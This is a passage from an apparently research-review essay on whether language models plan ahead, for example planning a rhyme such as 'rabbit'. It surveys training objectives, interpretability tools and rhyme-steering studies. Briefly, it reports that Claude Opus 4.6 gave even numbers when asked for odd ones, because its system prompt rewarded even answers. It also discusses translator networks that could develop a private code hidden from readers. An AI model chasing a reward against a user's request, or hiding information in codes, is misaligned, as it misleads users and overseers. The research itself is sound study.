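The model copies $x_n$ when the switch is off and needs the sines of the ten previous numbers when it is on. It can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in its first layer at position $n$, even though the value isn't needed there, and let later positions add up the stored sines. Otherwise, a later position has to compute all ten sines at once.

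The ordinary model learned to store the sines. With the switch always on, its loss was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. Even at $p=0.01$, where about 90% of the stored values would never be needed, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10 (both divided by $p$). Linear probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the ordinary model's hidden states after the first layer. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation.

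Wu and colleagues found a similar result with multiplication. They padded numbers with zeros, which are trivial to predict but give the model extra positions at which to calculate. With padding to ten digits, an ordinary model multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, while a myopic one did so 5% of the time. Without the extra padding, the myopic model's accuracy rose to 39%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training did not reward the myopic model for calculating at the zeros, and that the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

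The effect was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 64-token passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. Removing all information from earlier positions raised the loss to 5.33, so the myopic model kept most of the benefit of earlier text. Preparing for later positions also worsened the ordinary model's immediate predictions very little. Another model, which used the ordinary model's hidden states from earlier positions but was trained only on immediate predictions, had a loss just 0.02 lower.

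Wu and colleagues fine-tuned open Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that larger models are more likely to adapt earlier words to a planned one. But all the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it was for the larger ones to unlearn storing information for later tokens. Even 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, so we can't infer how large the gap would be in a model like Claude.

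### Planning can also help with the next token

A small myopia gap is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem. Even myopic training would reward representing "accountant" early, because this helps the model choose "an" as the next word. Wu and colleagues would have to count that representation as a breadcrumb, while Hanna and Ameisen count it as backward planning. Working out which rhyme a poet is heading for can also help a model trained on human verse predict the poet's next word slightly better. Conversely, the transformer that stored sines was pre-caching without representing any particular later output. A gap averaged over ordinary passages is also weak evidence about couplets, which make up a tiny share of the text.

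Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, make a more general case that next-token training encourages planning over whole responses. The probability of the next token $x$ after a prompt $I$ is an average over every response $s$ that could follow:

$$P(x\mid I)=\sum_s P(x\mid s)\,P(s\mid I).$$

The equation, written as an integral, is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any predictor. A model can get the left-hand side right without computing anything that corresponds to the right-hand side.

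Yan and colleagues also asked two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to list random guesses of people's heights, and used the hidden states to predict later guesses. Predictions were much less accurate further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens they improved as the list grew, until the hidden states explained nearly 80% of the variance for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. They suggest that a model settles on a plan as the context fills with its own text, which is more familiar to it than a human prompt. I would expect a similar improvement from any list that falls into a repeating pattern, and these lists may have done so because the models always wrote their most probable token.

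### When the training text gives away the answer

In training, a model predicts each token from the actual text before it, even where it would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this method, called teacher forcing, can remove the incentive to look ahead. Their argument differs from the familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes, because that complaint assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well.

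Their example is a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, where several separate arms lead away from a start node. Suppose the arms are 5→8→3→9 and 5→1→7→4. The prompt lists the six edges in random order, then gives the start (5) and the goal (9). The correct answer is 5, 8, 3, 9.

Only the 8 requires planning, because the model has to work out which arm ends at 9. This is easy to do backward from the 9, since only 3 leads to 9, only 8 leads to 3, and only 5 leads to 8. But when the model is trained to predict the 3, teacher forcing has already supplied the 8, so the model only needs to find the edge that begins with 8. It can find the 9 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

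Once the model has learned the cheat, the first step is the only token left from which it could learn to search backwards. That token gives very little guidance, because getting one step of the search wrong usually produces a wrong answer, just as getting every step wrong would.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 such graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ arms they found the right path only about $1/d$ of the time, as if they had picked an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path backwards solved the task, so the networks could learn the steps. Replacing the answer tokens in the input with a dummy token, which makes the cheat impossible, also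 worked on some of the easier graphs.

The off-diagonal gradients don't help much here. Once a single lookup is enough to predict the later nodes, the loss on them is close to zero, so almost no gradient from them reaches the position where the model chooses an arm. Something similar could happen with verse. If the training text supplies "His hunger was like a starving", a model can often predict "rabbit" from those words and the rhyme, so the loss on "rabbit" does little to train the model to choose that word at the newline. The loss on the words in between may do more, if anticipating the ending makes those words easier to predict.

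### How general is the failure?

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that teacher forcing would cause similar problems in story-writing, where an author has to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. They didn't test this, and later work suggests that even the result on graphs depends on training details.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure on graphs with as few as nine nodes, then made the task learnable with small changes. One change hid some of the correct answer tokens during training. Another listed each arm's edges in order, still mixed with edges from other arms. These changes worked less well as the graphs grew. Frydenlund concludes that the cheat isn't the only cause of the failure, and that models need training examples that break the backward search into smaller parts.

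*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* blames the next-token objective itself, and holds that it fails even with enough data.

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that ordinary next-token transformers learn the task if they also train on predicting the text that describes the graph, as in pre-training. The disagreement with *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) may therefore result from a difference in which tokens count towards the loss. But as the graphs grew, next-token models needed far more examples than diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order and learned to start from the goal. When both kinds of model had to write the path backwards, they needed similar amounts of data.

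Training a model to predict several tokens at once also helps it plan. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two arms of five nodes each. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they were given, while models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. In a simplified two-layer model, the researchers traced the improvement to a backward search, in which the first layer attends to the goal and the second finds the node that leads to it. The extra prediction gives the first layer a training signal of its own.

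They then replaced the star with a tree that branches at every step, so a model can no longer work out the next node from the previous one alone. Next-token models now improved with more data and parameters, although multi-token models still did better in most settings. The improvement partly supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis, since next-token models started to learn once the cheat was removed. But the remaining gap shows that multi-token training does more than block the cheat.

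### Preparation depends on the task

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used their mutual-information measure to compare next-token and multi-token training in small GPT-style models, on an artificial grammar and on path-finding. On the grammar, the information that states before the output held about later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. Multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly.

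On short path-finding problems, the states before the output held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first under both kinds of training. This would make sense if the models worked backwards from the goal. So next-token training doesn't always produce short-sighted models, though this task was more forgiving than the star graph because each problem had two correct paths.

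The second correct path made another comparison possible. When a model wrote one correct path, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information its earlier states held about the other, relative to an incorrect decoy:

| Paths | Training | Accuracy | Information about the unused correct path, relative to the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Short | Several tokens | 88% | 6.29 |
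| Long | Next token | 60% | 1.45 |
| Long | Several tokens | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models kept some information about a correct answer that they didn't give. They may have needed it to choose between the paths, or it may have been left over from processing the graph. Multi-token training clearly improved accuracy on long paths, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference in planning between the two kinds of training.

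### Does reinforcement learning add planning?

Reinforcement learning seems better suited to teaching a model to plan. The model writes a whole response, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. Training can therefore reinforce an early token because the response ended well. The model also has to continue from its own earlier tokens rather than from a correct text.

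In some cases, though, the difference from next-token training is small. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a method that trains a model on its own successful responses. In the setting it studies, the first round is equivalent to next-token training on a different mixture of short and long responses. On the star graph, training a model that guesses on its own correct answers would just repeat the paths it had already trained on, unless the model also wrote out its search.

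*CARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat training on example answers across its planning benchmarks. It suggests that the example answers encouraged memorisation because they often left out the reasoning and gave only one of several valid solutions. But a model can do better on such benchmarks by writing better plans, with no change in what it plans internally.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning, on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The two models' top choices of token differed at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions, and the base model's everywhere else, recovered 90.5% of the improvement in accuracy on a single attempt. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

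The base model could already carry out most of a solution once the trained model had chosen a few tokens for it. The trained model may plan better, choosing those tokens because of what they lead to. It may also have just learned to use tokens that happen to help, which seems more likely for "Alright". To find out, researchers would need to examine the hidden states at the positions where the two models choose different tokens.

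Nainani and colleagues examined Gemma-2-2B's internal features before and after instruction tuning. They took 24 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, 13 by planning and 11 by improvising, according to their criteria. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often had planning features too, but some represented the wrong token. On one task, it had features for both the right continuation and a wrong one, and suppressing the feature for the wrong one made the model produce the correct formula.

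Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines plans that the base model can already form. Their comparison favours the tuned model because they chose only tasks that it could solve. They expected reinforcement learning to strengthen planning, but they didn't isolate its effect.

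## What did the rhyming experiments on Claude show?

Training can encourage a model to prepare for later words, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do so in any given line. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. Much of the later work on planning starts from their couplet about a carrot.

### Building an attribution graph

The study used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It begins with the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

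$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. About 235 of the 30 million features in Claude's transcoder were active on an average token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it did not capture a fair amount of what the MLP blocks do.

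To study a single prompt, the researchers replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features and make two adjustments. They add back the transcoder's errors as constants, which makes the substitute's output on that prompt identical to Claude's. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each earlier one) at their values from the original run, and do the same for the divisors that rescale the residual stream. One feature's direct effect on another is then a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct routes from $s$ to a later feature $t$, the effect is

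$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

An attribution graph maps these effects. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens, and its edges are the products $A_{s\to t}$. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm works back from the output and keeps only the most influential parts. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then manually group the remaining features that seem to have the same role. The "rabbit" features in the couplet are one of these groups.

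Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information travelled from the newline to the end of the line, but not why the model attended to the newline. This leaves a gap in an account of planning, since a stored plan is useless unless later positions retrieve it. The substitute model might also reach the same answer as Claude through a different computation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself.

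### The route to "rabbit"

They had Claude write its most probable token at every step, then traced the graph back from "rabbit". Much of the important activity turned out to be at the newline, and not at the end of the line as improvisation would predict. The main route had three stages:

1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
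2. The rhyme features activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the last position before the rhyme, the "rabbit" features from the newline strengthened a separate group of features that make the model write "rabbit".

The graph also contained features for parts of the ending's sound, such as the "ab" in "grab". These may help explain why both candidates rhyme with all of "grab it", not just "it".

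The planning features were active only at the newline. This is a little unusual, because Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens. But they had seen models store information on line breaks and punctuation in other tasks. When they studied how Claude refuses harmful requests, for example, features for such requests often appeared on the line breaks after the user's message.

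These stages simplify how the model reached the final word. One late-layer feature became active just before "rabbit" and lowered that word's score, but raised the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure why such features are so common.

### Changing the features at the newline

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, which made Claude end the line in "habit". They also suppressed the rhyme features. Perrigo reports in the TIME article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* that the line then ended in "jaguar". The word fits the meaning of the line, since a jaguar can be starving, but it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". We would expect this if the suppressed features carried the sound of the ending and other features carried its meaning.

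The researchers then added a "green" feature, which they had found playing the same role in another poem. This feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. Claude wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense, but no longer rhymed. If Claude chose its endings only by checking the rhyme at the last moment, adding the feature at the newline should not have overridden "grab it" so easily. It is less clear whether the change replaced an existing plan or created one.

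To find out where the features mattered, Lindsey and colleagues repeated the intervention at one token after another. Each time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", added "green", and measured the probability of a different final word. Only the intervention at the newline had any effect.

Predictably, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features had no effect at positions other than the newline, because those features weren't active there. But the researchers could add "green" anywhere, and it changed the ending only when they added it at the newline. The newline is several words before the rhyme, so the intervention can't have worked just by raising the score of the next token.

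Jacopin points out that this position test covers a single poem and that the paper gives no numerical steering strength. The strength matters because this kind of test can be sensitive to it. In Jacopin's own experiments on small open models, where steering the newline didn't change the rhyme, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model and transcoder. No one outside Anthropic has been able to check the paper's Claude result from end to end, because the company owns both the model and the transcoder.

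Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc. To change an output, they often had to add a feature at well above its usual activation. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of the mechanism, so a normal-sized change leaves the rest of it working. That is plausible, but such large changes also push the model into states it may rarely reach on its own.

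### Words before the rhyme

These changes to the final word show forward planning. To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features appeared in this graph and promoted a group of features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". These in turn promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude dropped the comparison and used wording that suited "habit".

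This is the study's most direct evidence of backward planning, because it traces a path from the planned word to an earlier word and shows that interrupting that path changes the earlier word. However, it concerns only one word in one line.

Lindsey and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the whole second line under each intervention. They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared, since these frequencies are more informative than the single most probable line. The interventions changed the structure of the line as well as its ending.

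The researchers also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In some of the published examples, the whole line changed to fit the word. One poem opens with boxes of books, and Claude's original second line had them stacked to the ceiling. With "rabbit" added, the books held stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". Pages don't normally hop, so the verbs seem to have been chosen to fit "rabbit". In a poem about moonlight, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" both lead up to the last word.

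In other lines, the words before the ending adapted less. A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where only the place for an adjective prepares for "green". One line with "rabbit" added ended in "hare", which raises a question about what the feature stands for. Lindsey and colleagues presented these lines as a few of their successes, and the 70% figure counts only endings, so we can't use either to estimate how often the earlier words adapted.

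Hanna and Ameisen later removed the final word of a line and checked whether the rest still led to it. A similar test would have helped here, because without one readers have to judge the lines by eye. A model writing about rabbits because a researcher has added a rabbit feature might mention hopping whether or not it planned to end the line with "rabbit", so "hop and bounce" is persuasive but inconclusive evidence of planning.

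### How often did Claude plan?

The 70% figure also doesn't measure how often Claude plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Claude may not always plan. Given how much of the MLP output the transcoder failed to reproduce, the first explanation could account for many of the missing cases, but the study doesn't rule out the second.

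Lindsey and colleagues also say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the cases in the paper as existence proofs and acknowledge that they are a biased sample, since they chose successes that revealed something interesting. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only a few dozen words, which helps explain why the team didn't trace hundreds of couplets.

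One well-tested couplet in which Claude plans its rhyme would still be enough to refute the claim that a model trained to predict the next token can't plan at all. Showing what Claude usually does when it writes verse would require a sample that the researchers hadn't chosen for its results, and a method that could tell whether Claude had no plan or the method had failed to find the feature representing it.

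### Turning hidden states into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, another team at Anthropic, studied the same couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained a pair of networks to translate a hidden state into ordinary text and back. This lets researchers read what the state seems to represent without first labelling thousands of features.

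Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a prompt in which a hidden state takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description of that state. The second, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recover the original hidden state. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the state came from. If $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the average of

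$$\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, giving it a higher reward when its description leads to a more accurate reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, then trained both networks on its summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the hidden states. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

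The researchers checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

At the newline after "grab it", the description of Opus 4.6's hidden state mentioned a rabbit again and again, although the model had not yet written the word. To test whether this information affected the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a steering direction $\Delta$, which they added at the newline, in one layer only:

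$$h\;\to\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the hidden state. At $\alpha=0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state, which is a large change.

From that strength upwards, no lines ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, and one new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that steering worked only about half the time. Even after "rabbit" had gone, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because some partly broke down. In one, the model added a bracketed note explaining that it intended some humour. Another compared the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

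They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or have been reproduced badly by the reconstructor. They also replaced the whole hidden state at the newline with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism.

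The Haiku result is useful support for the original study because the method doesn't depend on the transcoder's features. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker. The newline state clearly influences the ending, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered only at the newline, so their test can't show whether other positions would have worked as well. The test also provides little evidence of backward planning, because in the published example "starving" became "ferocious", but "His hunger was like a" stayed the same and suits either animal.

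The edited description contained the words "mouse" and "house", so some of the effect may have come from steering making those words more likely in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for "mouse", and contrast the poem with an experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. They edited the description to say that the model would be penalised for even numbers, and steering with the difference between the two descriptions made odd answers more common. The edit changed only how the description presented the reward, so it couldn't have worked just by promoting a word the researchers had inserted. A similar test for verse might edit the description's account of the rhyme without naming a new ending.

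### When the description is wrong

The descriptions also contain false claims. In the poem test, they referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. The one at the newline also described "rabbit" as a word that had just appeared, though the first line ends in "it".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these errors confabulations. They studied them by checking descriptions against the texts the model had processed. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too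 noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

These checks are hard to apply to a planned word. They test claims about the text so far, which anyone can compare with the text, but there is no such record of planned words. Checking whether a claim recurs may not help much either, because the planning features in Haiku were active at only one position. By this standard, a claim about a plan stored that way would seem to deserve less trust.

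The verbaliser could also have worked out the rhyme itself, since it began as a copy of Opus 4.6, which can complete the couplet. If the hidden state contained only the carrot and the sound of "grab it", the verbaliser might still have mentioned a rabbit as the obvious way to finish the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could in principle infer things that are not in the hidden state. Finding "rabbit" in a description is therefore much like decoding the word from the hidden state with a powerful probe, and the case for planning in Opus 4.6 depends mainly on the steering test.

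## Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Three studies from 2026 looked for planned rhymes like Claude's in open models, which anyone can download. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because they tested different parts of planning. Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in all 23 models they tested, the smallest with one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters rarely prepare for a rhyme in the words before it. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that relies on the newline, where Claude's planning features were active.

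### Steering a couplet to a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To move a couplet from family $A$ to family $B$, they calculated

$$s_{A\to B}^{(l,i)} = m\left(\bar{x}_{B}^{(l,i)}-\bar{x}_{A}^{(l,i)}\right),$$

where $\bar{x}_{B}^{(l,i)}$ is the average hidden state at layer $l$ and position $i$ over the training lines for $B$. With $m=1$, the vector equals the average difference between the two families. They set $m$ to 1.5 because slightly larger changes worked more consistently. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and the model then wrote the second line.

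One test line was "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B normally continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In most models, steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the weakest at rhyming. These are best-case results, because for every pair of families the researchers used the layer and position where steering had the largest effect.

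Jacopin repeated the procedure on three of the 23 models, with mixed results. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering cut the rate of correct rhymes from 60% to 30%, as expected if it pulls the model away from the original rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, slightly weaker steering raised the rate by 20 percentage points. The steering vectors ranged in length from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier can make changes of very different sizes. But Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B still responded in opposite directions when Jacopin matched the size of the change, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

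Steering a model towards a particular word was harder. Maar and colleagues calculated a vector from first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", then added it at the newline after a line ending in "tight". This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Only a few lines were suggestive enough to use, so the vector may have been poor. Still, the result suggests that the newline in these models specifies a sound more firmly than a word, whereas in Claude, features for "rabbit" itself were active at the newline.

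### Does the second line lead to the rhyme on its own?

A new last word shows only that steering changed the ending. To find out whether the earlier words in the line led up to it, Maar and colleagues used their regeneration test, in which the model fills in a line's missing last word without seeing the first line. They counted how often the word the model filled in belonged to the original rhyme family.

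Some families contain more common words than others, so a model will sometimes produce a word from the right family by chance. Maar and colleagues estimated this chance level from how often the regenerated word fell into each of the other families. All 23 models scored above this level, and larger and instruction-tuned models generally did better.

Topic alone could explain some of this success, so the results for steered lines are more informative. In Maar and colleagues' test, the models regenerated the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they regenerated the original rhyme from unsteered lines. Steering before the second line began therefore changed that line's wording in a way that favoured the new ending, which is the best evidence of backward planning in open models.

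But the steering vector may carry meaning as well as sound. Many "-ight" words are about light or darkness, and the vector, an average over lines that end in them, probably reflects this. A model steered with it might write about a golden glow without aiming for a rhyme. The test also doesn't show how early the preparation began, since one suitable word, such as "golden" before "light", could be enough to pass.

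Maar and colleagues looked for earlier effects by comparing the model's predictions at each token of a line with and without steering. In one line by Gemma3 27B, steering towards "-ight" changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all", so steering can affect the start of a line. However, neither word obviously leads to an "-ight" word.

### How Qwen-3 fetches a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the mechanism behind rhyming in five Qwen-3 models. They had a larger Qwen-3 model write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines. Each of the five models then completed the couplets, always choosing the most probable next token. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowels had to match, as in "craze" and "page".

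For each model, they built attribution graphs for up to 100 couplets that it had rhymed correctly. One example from the 14-billion-parameter model begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the graphs showed a common process:

1. At the end of the first line, some features represent the sound of the rhyme and others mark the end of a line of verse.
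2. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
3. A few tokens before the end, "near end of line" features become active. They make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features act as a marker.
4. Attention copies the rhyme's sound into the second line, where it raises the scores of words that rhyme.
5. Once the model has written the rhyme, end-of-line features make it stop.

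To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the "near end of line" features soon after the second line began. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before. Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line had a similar effect.

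They also blocked attention to the first line in the five attention heads most affected by the "near end of line" features. Rhyming fell again, though by less, so these heads seem to carry only part of the information.

Qwen-3 has the sound of the rhyme available from the start of the second line, but seems to make little use of it until the line is almost over. This is much closer to improvisation than to the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

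### Do the new words suit the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added features from a couplet with a different rhyme, at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, although an improvising model would also take its rhyme sound from the first line.

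Steering also changed the middle of the line. In the same two models, steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than randomly sampled lines did. To check whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen used their test for backward planning. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while they kept steering it. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both.

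Hanna and Ameisen also had the model finish the lines without steering. The original rhyme appeared almost every time after the original line, but only about 60% of the time after the steered one. This could mean that the model had worded the original line to lead to its rhyme. However, they had used only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, which inflates the score for the original lines. They conclude that there was no strong backward planning, though results for the two largest models gave slight evidence of it.

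Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and both passed the regeneration test. The different conclusions must come at least partly from the methods. In the context-licensing test, steering is still pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finishes the line, so a slight advantage from the wording could be hard to detect. The regeneration test removes every source of the rhyme except the wording, so it can detect even a little preparation.

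The two studies also steered the models differently. Hanna and Ameisen selected features using a rule based on short tokens that share a sound, and they acknowledge that it misses many relevant features. If some of the missed features shape the middle of the line, steering could change the rhyme without changing how the line leads up to it. Maar and colleagues' vector includes everything that differs on average between two sets of lines, so it is more likely to capture those features, but also to bring in unrelated meaning.

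Both sets of results would fit a model that prepares only a few words ahead. In a small minority of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for the exact rhyming word active just before the phrase leading up to it, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". When they used features of this kind to steer the model in ordinary prose, it produced a coherent sentence that contained the word and had adapted to it only about 10% of the time. These features may help the model write a short phrase, but there is little evidence that they organise a whole line.

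### Which models use the newline?

Ma and Rui asked where in the text a model stores the information it uses to rhyme. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each open model write new ones. They then trained probes to predict the model's rhyming word from its hidden states at various positions. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, and their probes on ordinary text had failed at that distance.

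In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. They used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". For each pair, they replaced one hidden state at a time and drew 20 completions.

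Gemma-3-27B behaved differently from all the other models. In its early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but this effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At the same point, patching the newline began to change the rhyme, and at layer 33 it produced the other prompt's rhyme in 63% of completions. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the last word to the newline. The 63% figure is rough because there were so few pairs, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word worked in every layer, while patching the newline had almost no effect. Even when Ma and Rui replaced the newline's hidden states in all layers at once, no model except Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes more than 7% of the time.

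They traced the handoff to a few attention heads. Replacing the output of any one head at the newline did nothing, so they ranked the heads by how strongly the newline attended to the last word and replaced the top ones together. Replacing the top three had almost no effect, but replacing the top five led the model to produce the other rhyme 46% of the time.

The heads' outputs might also have carried information from elsewhere in the text. To rule this out, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's hidden state, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The other rhyme appeared 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole newline state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

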